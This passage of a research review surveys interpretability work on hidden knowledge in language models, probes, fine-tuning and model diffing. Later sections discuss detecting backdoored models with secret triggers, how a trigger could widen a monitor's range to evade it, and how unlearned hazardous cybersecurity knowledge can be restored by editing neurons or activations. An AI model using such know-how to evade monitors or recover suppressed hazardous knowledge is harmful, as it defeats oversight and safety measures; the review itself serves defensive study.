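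These measures can give different results for the same fact. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, while a probe on its activations ranked "Volvo Buses" first. Fine-tuning the model on the makers of other vehicles might or might not correct its answer. If the model learned that several other Volvo buses have a crab emblem in a novel, it might or might not say that the B58 has one too. Gekhman and colleagues tried only asking and probing, but other researchers have tried fine-tuning and new learning on other facts.

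### Right answers that a model almost never gives

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For each question they collect possible answers, score every answer with some method, and calculate

K = (right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right-wrong pairs)

This is much like an AUROC for a single question. The table gives the scores for the bus. The third column is the probability that the model writes the answer, and the fourth is the probability that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

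| Answer | Right? | Writes it | Calls it true | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of a right answer and a wrong one. The model's probability of writing an answer ranks the right one higher in three pairs, its probability of calling an answer true does so in five, and the probe's score does so in all eight. But the probe's highest score, for "Volvo Buses", was only 0.465, so a cut-off of 0.5 would have excluded every answer. The probe's result therefore counts as knowledge only in the sense that the right answers rank above the wrong ones.

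Gekhman and colleagues call the probe's score internal and the first two kinds of score external, because those two use only the model's output probabilities. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score. They tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for hidden knowledge using about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model wrote 1,000 answers to each question, and another language model marked them.

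The probe had the highest average K for all four kinds of question on all three models. It beat the best external score by 40% on average, but by 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. The best external method was always asking the model to judge an answer, so a model can recognise some correct answers that it fails to give itself.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues then added the right answer by hand, and in 9% of questions the probe ranked it above every wrong answer. The probe can't have done this just by detecting likely answers. It could have learned to detect them, because its training examples paired the model's most likely answer, when that was right, with a randomly sampled wrong one. But it would then have ranked the added answer near the bottom, since the model never wrote it.

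Some of the 9% may be luck. A random ranking puts a single right answer above four wrong ones one time in five, so the figure is stronger evidence for questions that drew many different wrong answers. The average K doesn't have this problem, but the probe had the advantage of training on labelled answers to the same kinds of question, while the external scores came from the model without such training. Fine-tuning the model to judge answers on the same labelled examples would show how much of the 40% comes from the training.

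The probe can also pick the right answer only if that answer is among the candidates. Choosing from 1,000 answers the model had written, the probe raised accuracy from 21.2%, for the model's default answer, to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the candidates had always included the right answer.

### Facts that appeared once in training

A model's unexpected right answer may come from knowledge or from a guess, and it's hard to tell which without the training text. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public. They searched that text for the names of people, places and other entities, then wrote four-option questions about entities that appear either very often or exactly once.

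| OLMo 2 model | Accuracy, frequent | Accuracy, seen once | Probe score, frequent | Probe score, seen once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 86.5% | 53.6% | 82.3 | 84.3 |
| 13B | 87.7% | 60.9% | 82.8 | 82.2 |
| 32B | 92.2% | 68.2% | 72.3 | 84.3 |

The models were much less accurate about rare entities than about frequent ones, but the probe score was at least as high for the rare ones. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models encode rare facts but often fail to retrieve them, and that larger models fail less often.

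The 84% and 54% compared in the abstract measure different things. The probe score measures how well a linear function of the activations separates correct from incorrect, and guessing gets 50% on a balanced choice between two classes but 25% on a question with four options. Ye and colleagues warn against comparing the values directly and compare ranks instead. Among 24 combinations of model size, frequency and prompt, rare facts in the 7B model ranked 23rd by accuracy and joint 9th by probe score. The ranks are better evidence of a mismatch, but they don't show how large it is.

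The probe may also be responding to something other than the fact. Gekhman and colleagues point out that a classifier can separate right from wrong statements by detecting the model's uncertainty, and that a model can know an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. This is partly why they rank all the candidate answers to a question.

Some of the shortfall in accuracy comes from the format. Five example questions in the prompt raised the 7B model's accuracy on rare entities from 53.6% to 63.3% without any change to its weights, but didn't help the 32B model.

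Ye and colleagues also asked about events after the models' release. The 7B model's probe scores were 61 and 64 on the two sets of new questions, compared with 80 and 83 on material from its training text. The 32B model's scores on new events were about 51. The probe therefore seems to depend on what the model learned in training. But Ye and colleagues had removed every new question that any of the three models could answer without answer options, and they acknowledge that this biases the set towards failure.

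### Memorised biographies

A model can also reproduce a fact perfectly while probes and fine-tuning fail to recover it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this with models they trained from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gives a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work, one per sentence. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on October 2, 1996, studied at MIT and worked at Meta.

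In the simplest dataset, each person has one biography and the sentences always come in the same order. After hundreds of passes through this data, the models predicted the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on the other half. Deeb and Roger use the same split to test unlearning.

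Fine-tuning all the weights made the models almost perfect on the people in the training questions and nearly useless on everyone else. Trying many LoRA settings, a 682-million-parameter model and 1,350 passes through the biographies didn't change this. The main exception was the birth date, which always came straight after the name in the biographies. The fine-tuned model got it right 33% of the time.

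More varied biographies made a large difference:

| Biographies of each person | Accuracy on the other half after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| One, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| One wording in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li stopped the model at various points in a biography and trained a classifier to predict each fact from the final layer's activations. They also allowed a small adjustment to the layer that turns tokens into vectors. With one fixed biography per person, the classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where its accuracy rose to almost 100%. The model had apparently learned to associate Meta with the combination of Anya's birth date and university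 rather than with her name. With five varied biographies per person, every fact was readable as soon as the model had processed the person's name.

Across datasets, the accuracy of classifiers trained on the name alone closely tracked the accuracy after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning couldn't get the model to answer with facts that the classifiers couldn't read from the name.

All the facts were in the weights, since the model could complete each biography. But it needed the earlier sentences to do so, and a question contains only the name. An investigator without the original text would have concluded from both methods that the model knew nothing about Anya's career. A relearning test can therefore fail even when the facts are still in the weights.

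This failure is probably less common in models trained on internet text, which repeats well-known facts in many forms. That repetition may also help models recall rare facts. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", people with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding a large body of general text did not have this effect, so the extra biographies have to resemble the rare ones. A similar effect may explain why OLMo 2 could answer questions about entities it had seen only once.

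When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, accuracy on the other half was 86.6%, even with one fixed biography per person. Questions included in the original training can change how the model stores facts, while fine-tuning seems to come too late to do so.

### Recalled facts that don't support reasoning

A model may answer a direct question correctly and still be unable to use the answer. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned six Qwen2.5 and LLaMA 3 models on facts from a biomedical and an academic database. The models could answer at most about 6% of questions on these facts before this training and at least 97% afterwards.

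In a harder test, models had to combine two facts. For example, if a model had learned that embryos express the protein IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3, Dai and colleagues would ask it which drug targets the proteins that embryos express. The models got only 5% to 18% of these questions right.

The missing information was often in the activations, but at a layer where the model didn't use it. Dai and colleagues reran questions the model had failed, copied the activations at the first entity's name ("embryo" in the example) from one layer to another, and let the model continue. With the best choice of layers, accuracy on the biomedical questions rose from 11.4% to 54.2% for Qwen2.5-3B. Across all the models and both databases, it rose by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2. The best layers to copy from were early or late, and the best to copy into were in the middle, where Dai and colleagues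 think the model combines facts.

These figures are upper limits, because finding the best layers requires knowing the right answers. Copying activations from an unrelated fact also helped a little, raising the same model's score to 18.4%, so part of the gain comes just from disturbing the model. Asking the model to reason in writing raised its score to 28.8%. For Qwen2.5-7B, written reasoning reached 39.0%, not far below the 50.4% from copying, so the larger model could use many of these facts if it wrote out the steps.

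Copying activations from a late layer into a middle one also gives the model extra processing, since they pass through the layers in between twice. But copying from early layers also worked, even though it skips some processing, so extra processing can't be the whole explanation.

Dai and colleagues then added a term to the fine-tuning loss that makes the middle layer's activations at the entity's name resemble those of a later layer. This nearly doubled accuracy on the two-step questions for two Qwen2.5 models and raised it by about 20% in relative terms for two LLaMA 3.2 models. Direct recall stayed the same. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't encourage this resemblance, because once the model recalls a fact, the loss is close to zero and the weights hardly change.

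All of these facts were new to the models, and Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more shallowly than pretraining does. The results may therefore exaggerate how often a model fails to use what it learned from ordinary text.

### From Paris to a crab

In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) studied facts that models learned in pretraining. They call a fact active if the model can build new knowledge on it, and inert if the model can recall it but can't build on it in a given task.

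To test this, they take a relation the model already knows, such as which continent a place is in, and give each answer an arbitrary new label. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". The new relation is

new label of a place = π(continent of that place)

where π is the random assignment of animals to continents. The model then learns the new labels for some places, in sentences about a made-up novel in which every place has an animal as its emblem. It learns that Paris has a crab, but nobody tells it that the animals have anything to do with continents. The test is whether it gives Munich a crab as well.

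Mehri and Schütze measured three things for each relation. Recall is how often the original model, given "Paris is located in", ranks "Europe" above the other continents. Generalisation is how often the fine-tuned model gives the right animal for places that weren't in the fine-tuning data, in a sentence with new wording. Linear readability, which they call Pre-linearity, is how well a linear probe can predict the continent from the original model's activations at the place's name.

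The probe compresses these activations to 16 numbers before classifying them. Mehri and Schütze divided the places used for fine-tuning into ten groups and tested the probe on each group after training it on the other nine, choosing the layer without using the group being tested. When scoring the probe, they gave every continent equal weight and subtracted the score for always guessing the most common answer. They did not use the places reserved for the final test in any of these steps.

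They did the same for 70 relations on 11 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The relations included the manufacturers of products, the headquarters of companies, and the regions, elevations and populations of towns. Fine-tuning changed all the weights and continued until every model had learned all of its training labels, so none of the failures on new places came from too little training.

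Each model has a correlation between linear readability and generalisation, calculated across the 70 relations. The table gives the lowest and highest values among the 11 models. A controlled correlation is the correlation that remains after removing from both quantities the part predictable from the control.

| Predictor of generalisation | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Linear readability | 0.87 to 0.92 |
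| Linear readability, controlling for recall | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Linear readability, with all four controls | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Recall, controlling for linear readability | 0.40 to 0.58 |

The four controls are recall, the number of possible answers, the number of subjects (such as places) in the fine-tuning data, and how often those subjects occur in a large public collection of pretraining text. With a correlation of 0.9, a straight line through the 70 points accounts for 81% of the variation in generalisation. Recall also predicts generalisation, but mostly because the relations a model recalls well tend to be linearly readable.

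The choice of labels hardly mattered. On the smallest model, Mehri and Schütze replaced the animals with words from 13 other categories, such as artefacts and events, and the correlation stayed between 0.91 and 0.93. When they reassigned the animals at random and repeated the fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.92 or 0.93.

Mehri and Schütze also looked at the fine-tuned model's mistakes. If the model gives Munich the label "zebra", which stands for Asia, it has in effect put Munich in Asia. They translated 37,571 wrong labels back in this way and checked which of several possible explanations pointed to the same wrong answer, dividing the credit equally when more than one did. The probe's top three answers received 21.5% of the credit, compared with 8.8% when the wrong answers were shuffled among the subjects. The original model's top three answers received 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after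 shuffling. So the fine-tuned model tended to make the probe's mistakes, although most of the credit went to other explanations or to none.

### Why probes and fine-tuning might agree

The names of the classes make no difference to a linear probe, so sorting cities into "crab" and "zebra" is the same problem as sorting them into Europe and Asia. In Mehri and Schütze's experiment, the probe and the fine-tuned model also learn from the same cities. If a flat surface separates the activations for European cities from those for Asian ones, a change to the weights that moves the model's answer for Paris towards "crab" will tend to move its answer for Munich the same way. If the European cities are scattered among the others, the model may have to memorise each city's label separately and will learn nothing about Munich.

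The linear approximation to fine-tuning predicts the same result, because its features include the activations a probe reads. Mehri and Schütze trained all the weights for 20 passes, so the approximation may not hold exactly, but the shared mistakes suggest fine-tuning still built on the structure the probe had found.

The correlation can't prove this, because Mehri and Schütze compared relations that differ in many ways and didn't change the linear readability of any of them. One possible common cause is how strongly a name suggests the answer. Someone who has never heard of Kiruna may guess from its spelling that it is a Nordic town, and both a probe and a fine-tuned model could do the same without having stored any fact about it. Mehri and Schütze left out two relations about spelling, but none of the four controls measures how strongly a name suggests the answer.

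Recall is also a noisy measure of stored knowledge, because it is tested with only one wording per relation and a model may do badly because that wording is awkward. Controlling for recall therefore removes only part of the influence of stored knowledge, and the rest may be wrongly attributed to linear readability.

Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment is stronger evidence in one respect, because they intervened. When they varied the biographies, the facts became easier both to read from the name and to extract by fine-tuning. The varied text could still have caused the two improvements separately. Dai and colleagues changed the activations directly, which made the model use its facts more often, but they didn't measure how easy the facts were to read linearly. A more direct test would make one relation easier to read linearly without changing how well the model recalls it, then check whether the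 model generalises better from new labels.

If probes and fine-tuning do depend on the same structure, they will often miss the same facts, as they both missed Anya's employer. Trying both on a fact therefore gives less independent evidence than it seems to. The two methods can still give different results, as they did after unlearning with RMU.

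## Comparing a fine-tuned model with the model it came from

Researchers have to think of a fact before they can probe a model for it or fine-tune the model to reveal it. Comparing two versions of a model, which is called model diffing, avoids this because anything that training changed makes the weights differ, even if nobody suspected the change. Anthropic compares model diffing to the tools programmers use to review an update, which show the 50 lines of code that changed so that programmers don't have to reread a million.

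A neural network has no such lines. Fine-tuning may change billions of weights by tiny amounts, and a single change means little by itself, so researchers have to condense the changes into something readable. They can start from either of two differences:

weight difference = θ_ft − θ_base

activation difference on x = f(θ_ft, x) − f(θ_base, x)

Here θ_base is the weights before fine-tuning and θ_ft is the weights after. The weight difference, θ_ft − θ_base, can be computed without any input, while the activation difference depends on the text x. If fine-tuning taught the model to react only to a secret phrase, the activations may differ little on a text without that phrase.

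### Directions in the weight change

The simplest weight difference is a LoRA update with an inner dimension of 1, which can move a layer's output along only one direction. Full fine-tuning can change the output in thousands of directions at once. A singular value decomposition sorts them by size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, where σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

Each v picks out a pattern in the layer's input, and each u is the direction the layer has learned to output in response. The first few terms are the largest changes and often correspond to new behaviour in the model.

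A monitor can use these directions without any example of the behaviour. It takes the top u vectors from the attention and MLP matrices that write to the residual stream. While the model runs, the monitor calculates the cosine similarity between each u and the activations on each token, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. It records the range of values so far for each direction. If earlier prompts gave values between −0.1 and 0.2 for some direction and a new prompt gives 0.7, the monitor flags the new prompt.

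Researchers tested this on 13 models with backdoors, which misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. Depending on the model, the monitor flagged 44% to 100% of the responses to triggered prompts the first time they appeared, with false alarms on less than 1.2% of harmless ones. It completely neutralised the backdoor in nine of the 13 models. On three models that had gone through unlearning, it detected with up to 95.42% accuracy when the model was working on a removed topic. Prompts on a removed topic probably stand out because unlearning trained the model to react to them differently. This reaction isn't evidence that the model still knows the topic, but in some of these models, steering along the directions restored abilities that unlearning should have removed.

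On the worst of the backdoored models, the monitor at first missed more than half of the triggered responses. A trigger that appears while the monitor is still learning the usual range could also widen that range and make later uses harder to detect. Researchers also can't tell from the weights what a direction means. They collect the prompts that align with it most strongly, so they still need some text that happens to elicit the behaviour.

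### Training a model to describe its own change

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces Diff Interpretation Tuning, a method that aims to describe weight changes in words. It resembles earlier work by Pan and colleagues, who trained a language model to answer questions about activations.

They start with one model M and fine-tune many copies of it, each with a known change δᵢ. They then train a single LoRA adapter A, the same for all the copies, to minimise

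average over i of −log P(yᵢ | q; M + δᵢ + A)

where q is a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" and yᵢ is the right answer for copy i. Because the weight changes simply add up, their order doesn't matter. One can think of M + δ + A as a fine-tuned model that has learned to describe itself. One can equally think of M + A as an interpreter whose input is the weight change δ.

For the main experiment, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned 4,760 copies, each to bring up its own topic when the prompt contained a trigger. One copy brought up the NBA if the prompt began with a "SEP code" that started with 432, and otherwise answered normally. They trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on the other 100, without giving the adapter the trigger. A language model graded each guess from 1 to 5. As a comparison, another model guessed the topic from the fine-tuned copy's own answers,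 either to the direct question or to 20 chat questions.

| Method | SEP code | Invisible character at the start | Invisible character anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the topic | 1.21 | 1.19 | 1.23 |
| 20 chat questions | 1.38 | 1.69 | 2.31 |
| Diff Interpretation Tuning | 4.76 | 4.66 | 4.58 |

The adapter never saw an invisible-character trigger in training, so it can't have relied on the form of the SEP codes. When Goel and colleagues added the correct SEP code to the 20 chat questions, the comparison method did about as well as the adapter, so the adapter had made up for not knowing the trigger.

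A correct answer from the adapter has to come from the test copy's weight change, because nothing in M, the adapter or the question links that particular copy to the NBA.

The adapter was trained on LoRA updates with an inner dimension of 1, but it also worked well on updates with larger inner dimensions. On fully fine-tuned copies, it did well for Gemma3-4B and noticeably worse for Qwen3-4B. In a second experiment, Goel and colleagues trained each copy on 100 news stories that elaborated on one headline without any single sentence stating it. The adapter had to produce the headline, and they report that its descriptions were accurate there too.

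The paper presents both experiments as proofs of concept. Each adapter learned to answer one fixed question, and training it required thousands of fine-tuned copies of the same original model. Every copy had exactly one hidden topic or headline, so the adapter never trained on a model that had learned many things at once or on one with nothing hidden.

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a wider range of behaviours. It reports that a single adapter generalises to models fine-tuned in very different ways and gives the best results so far on an existing auditing benchmark. The adapter also detected attacks that use encrypted text to hide harmful training done through a developer's fine-tuning service.

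### Differences on unrelated text

Subtracting activations is easier, since it requires no training at all. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text. For each of the first five tokens they calculated

δ̄ⱼ = average over texts x of [h_ft(x, j) − h_base(x, j)]

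where h(x, j) is the residual stream at token j in the middle layer. The texts had nothing to do with the subject of the fine-tuning, so one might expect the five averages to be close to noise.

The averages reflected what the model had learned. Minder and colleagues turned each average into words in two ways: they applied the model's output layer to it, and they inserted it into a prompt that repeats each of several words and looked at which word the model produced next. The second technique worked better. At the most informative position, 20% to 80% of its top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning. They also added a multiple of the average to the activations while the model answered unrelated prompts. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. When they added its average and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began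 to write about cat coffee.

The study covered 33 model organisms. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and six had been trained on harmful advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, which makes a model misbehave in other areas too. Another six played a game in which they hid a word and gave hints, and the last was the cat lover. To measure how informative the differences were, Minder and colleagues gave them to an auditing agent built on GPT-5. The agent could also send prompts to both models before it described what the fine-tuning was for. A comparison agent got the fine-tuned model's normal answers to the same 20 prompts instead of the differences. A language model given the correct answers graded the descriptions from 1 to 5.

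| The agent received | Extra prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Normal answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

For a model fine-tuned on false facts, a grade of 2 requires the agent to identify only the general topic, such as advice on baking cakes, while higher grades require particular claims, such as the instruction to bake at 450 degrees. In one example about cakes, the agent described technical culinary instruction with a scientific vocabulary and got a 3. The abstract's claim that the agent is "over 30 times better" at specific details comes from comparing 30% with 1%. The agent still missed most of the details in more than two-thirds of cases. The differences are therefore a good guide to the subject of the training but much less reliable for finding what the model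 learned about it.

Someone using this method may not have the version from just before the fine-tuning. For ten combinations of model and false fact, Minder and colleagues instead compared the fine-tuned model with the base model from before its chat training. The difference then also included the chat training, but the agent did about as well as before.

### What weakens the trace

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. Every document in the fine-tuning data is about cakes, so the model can lower its loss by leaning towards cakes all the time, whatever the text in front of it. To test this, they ran both models on the same text and replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along δ̄ with the original model's:

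h̃ = P h_base + (I − P) h_ft

where P projects onto δ̄. Suppose δ̄ points along the first coordinate, h_base is (1, 4) and h_ft is (3, 5). Then h̃ is (1, 5), which undoes the lean towards cakes and leaves everything else in place.

This replacement worsened all three models' predictions on the fine-tuning documents. On ordinary text, it improved the Qwen and Llama models' predictions, as expected if the bias is overfitting. The Gemma model's predictions got slightly worse on ordinary text, but about as much as when its activations were replaced along other directions for comparison.

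If the lean comes from the training data being so similar, more varied data should reduce it. Minder and colleagues tested this by adding ordinary web text to the 40,000 documents with false facts that the models trained on. As few as 4,000 added samples made the trace much weaker, and with 40,000, no agent's average score was above 2. However, the models also learned the false facts less well. This was most pronounced in Llama 3.2 1B, which lost its trace after the first 4,000 samples. In Qwen3 1.7B, a few relevant tokens remained with every mixture.

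A developer might therefore erase the trace unintentionally, since normal training data covers many subjects. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of ordinary chat training, and weaker, partly readable traces in vision-language models adapted to a particular domain. They conclude that the effect seems specific to narrow fine-tuning. They warn that narrowly trained model organisms may be poor stand-ins for models whose behaviour came from broad training, and recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour.

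### Crosscoders

An average over 10,000 texts hides any change that matters on only a few of them. Crosscoders keep the individual tokens. They extend the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of many thousands of directions and approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models:

h_base ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

h_ft ≈ z₁d₁′ + z₂d₂′ + …

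The coefficients z are the same for both models, and nearly all of them are zero on any one token. Each entry i has a direction dᵢ in the original model and dᵢ′ in the fine-tuned one. The usual way to find out which model an entry belongs to is to compare the lengths of the two:

R = |dᵢ| / (|dᵢ| + |dᵢ′|)

An entry with lengths of 0.5 and 0.5 has an R of 0.5 and is shared. With lengths of 0.1 and 0.9, R is 0.1, which suggests that the feature appeared during fine-tuning.

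That inference can be wrong. Early crosscoders kept the coefficients sparse by penalising their size. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Minder and others on two artefacts of this penalty, both of which make a shared feature look new. The penalty can shrink an entry's direction in one model to almost nothing even though that model uses the feature too, or it can split a single concept into two entries, one for each model. Later crosscoders avoid the penalty by keeping only a fixed number of the largest coefficients.

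Crosscoders can also miss real differences. A crosscoder is trained to reconstruct the activations of both models, so a dictionary entry that helps with both reduces the training loss more than one that helps with only one. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, demonstrated this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of the two simulated models. Every type of crosscoder they tried learned those 102 later than the shared concepts. When they reserved part of the dictionary for each model, the crosscoder found more of the exclusive concepts but generally also raised more false alarms. They consider this a good tradeoff for a safety audit, where missing a feature is worse than checking one unnecessarily.

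Narrow fine-tuning makes the problem worse, because the changes are small and rare and so contribute little to the reconstruction error. According to Kassem and colleagues, ordinary crosscoders consistently fail to find the features behind the new behaviour. Their Delta-Crosscoder adds a second loss for the difference itself:

L_Δ = |(h_ft − h_base) − (W_ft − W_base) z_Δ|²

W_base and W_ft contain the two sets of dictionary directions. The vector z_Δ leaves out the fifth of the dictionary reserved for shared features, so those can't account for the difference. The training text also changed. Besides web pages and chats, it includes 100,000 responses each from the original and fine-tuned models, and both models process all of them. The fine-tuned model's responses are more likely to contain whatever it has learned to do.

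They steered ten model organisms, of the same kinds that Minder and colleagues used, with the three entries that most clearly belonged to one model. They report that this reproducibly changed the trained behaviour in every setting, while the best entries from older crosscoders had no comparable effect. For a model with false facts about abortion in Kansas, the strongest entry responded to words about state votes, margins and turnout. For the model trained to express a love of cats, one entry responded to cats together with scores and levels, and another to plain numbers.

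The Delta-Crosscoder matches the simpler averages of Minder and colleagues, with no claim that it beats them. Its advantage is that it separates the changes into entries, each with example texts, and needs no agent to interpret them.

Kassem and colleagues also steer the original model with the entries they find. Earlier work showed that directions that control emergent misalignment exist in a model before fine-tuning but become reliably active only afterwards. A feature that stands out in a diff may therefore reflect an ability the model already had and now uses more, in which case fine-tuning elicited the ability rather than taught it.

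### Does a comparison need data like the hidden training data?

The main argument for reading weights is that activation methods can detect only behaviour that occurs on the texts researchers have. Someone auditing a model from an unknown source doesn't have its training data, and may have nothing similar. The results of Minder and colleagues look like a direct counterexample, since random web text was enough to identify the subject of the training.

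The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The trace that shows up on random text is a bias that is present all the time, and none of the four kinds of model organism in that study has a backdoor with a secret trigger. When developers train a model to respond to a trigger, they normally include prompts without it, so that the model learns to behave normally on those. This resembles the mixing that weakened the trace, so averages over unrelated text would probably do worse on backdoors. On the 13 backdoored models, the weight directions separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones well, but the monitor could detect a backdoor only once somebody used a trigger.

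The Delta-Crosscoder falls in between. Kassem and colleagues include the fine-tuning data when they have it, though they say leaving it out doesn't change the results qualitatively. The fine-tuned model's own responses may make up for some of the missing data.

Diff Interpretation Tuning needs no text except a question. But its adapter has to train on thousands of weight changes with known descriptions, and it will presumably work best if the unknown change resembles them. So the method needs similar fine-tuned copies instead of similar texts. These are easier to get, because researchers can make as many copies as they like and know the correct description of each, but they have to guess what kind of change to prepare for.

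The high scores all come from models with one planted change, and there is less evidence about models with broad training. Examining the top weight directions of three popular instruction-tuned models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, revealed behaviours as specific as marketing strategies and writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. This suggests that weights may keep readable traces of broad training when averaged activations on unrelated text don't. Jiralerspong and Bricken mention that Anthropic used model diffing on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to track how behaviour related to recognising tests emerged over training. There is no complete list of what the training changed in either case, so nobody can calculate what share of the changes the comparison found.

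### Single neurons and unlearning

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared models neuron by neuron as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme. The output of an MLP module is a sum over its neurons:

MLP output = m₁d₁ + m₂d₂ + …

Here mᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and dᵢ is a fixed column of the weight matrix that writes to the residual stream. The formula resembles a crosscoder's, but these directions are already in the model's weights, so nobody has to train a dictionary. Neuron i is also in the same position in both models, so researchers can check directly whether fine-tuning changed which text it responds to or what it writes.

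Many researchers avoid analyzing single neurons because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes a recent dispute about this. Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023, but now estimates from a random sample of 500 that about 70% have one main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who also advised on Minder and colleagues' study, doubts that such descriptions can be complete, because a neuron might have a harmless meaning by itself but a dangerous one in combination with another.

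In Shone and Dunlap's results, neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers that had labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour from the weights of model organisms with backdoors, emergent misalignment or preferences learned from numbers. Fine-tuning had mostly reused functions that the neurons had from pretraining.

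Shone and Dunlap also studied unlearning. They took 23 public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity and tested them on the 1,987 four-choice questions of WMDP-cyber. Some of these models score close to 25%, the rate expected from guessing, when they have to pick a letter. Shone and Dunlap instead compared the probability of the full text of each answer. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), a Spanish-language news article, reports that in 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

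Changes in the neurons suggest two ways of hiding an answer. The methods that looked best on the standard test work like a backdoor triggered by cybersecurity text. Certain neurons fire 20 to 100 times more strongly than before on cybersecurity text but stay weak on other text, and the added noise disrupts the computation of the answer. With four other methods (gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR), the model appears to compute the answer in the middle layers and suppress it near the end. These methods also do damage on ordinary text. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that they made neurons that were already active on all text fire 3 to 50 times more strongly, or hundreds of times more strongly with TAR.

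Shone and Dunlap also tried to reverse the changes by restoring a few dozen neurons to their earlier state, a small number given that one of the models has about 460,000. In several models, this moved some correct answers back to first place, while restoring random neurons had almost no effect. The result is suggestive but not conclusive, because the restored weights come from a model that knew the answers. Each neuron has thousands of weights, and the answers to 1,987 four-choice questions take only 3,974 bits, so a few dozen neurons could in principle contain some of the answers.

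Another experiment avoids this difficulty. Unlearning shifts the activations on cybersecurity questions in one common direction. Shone and Dunlap removed only this direction from the activations of models unlearned with two methods, K-FADE and CUT. The correct answer then ranked first on 72% to 84% of questions, up from 32% to 47%, according to 凤凰网. Deleting one direction from the activations can't put an answer into them, so the models must still have been computing most of these answers from their own weights and the question. If the percentages refer to the same questions as the ranking test, these models were among the nine that seemed to have forgotten most of the material, and fourteen out of 23 may be an underestimate.

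By itself, the ranking test has a weakness, because the wording of the options may give some answers away, as with WMDP's biology questions. The questions a model once answered correctly may be the ones with these giveaways. Testing a model that had never read the material would show how often the wording alone puts the correct answer first. But the deletions and the ranking support the conclusion Deeb and Roger reached with relearning tests, and they involve no fine-tuning that might have taught the answers.

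The two ways of hiding knowledge also affect what a probe can read. If the model computes the answer and suppresses it in later layers, a probe on the middle layers might find it. If noise disrupts the computation, a probe may find nothing until someone removes the noise, which would fit the low accuracy of probes after RMU.

Shone and Dunlap write that most of the methods they tested "appear to hide" hazardous knowledge, which is more cautious than some of the headlines. Infobae points out that they didn't test whether the models could help anyone carry out an attack. Shone and Dunlap suspect that a model may be unable to forget such knowledge completely because the knowledge is connected to other subjects, and they suggest keeping it separate right from the start of training.

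### What both versions share

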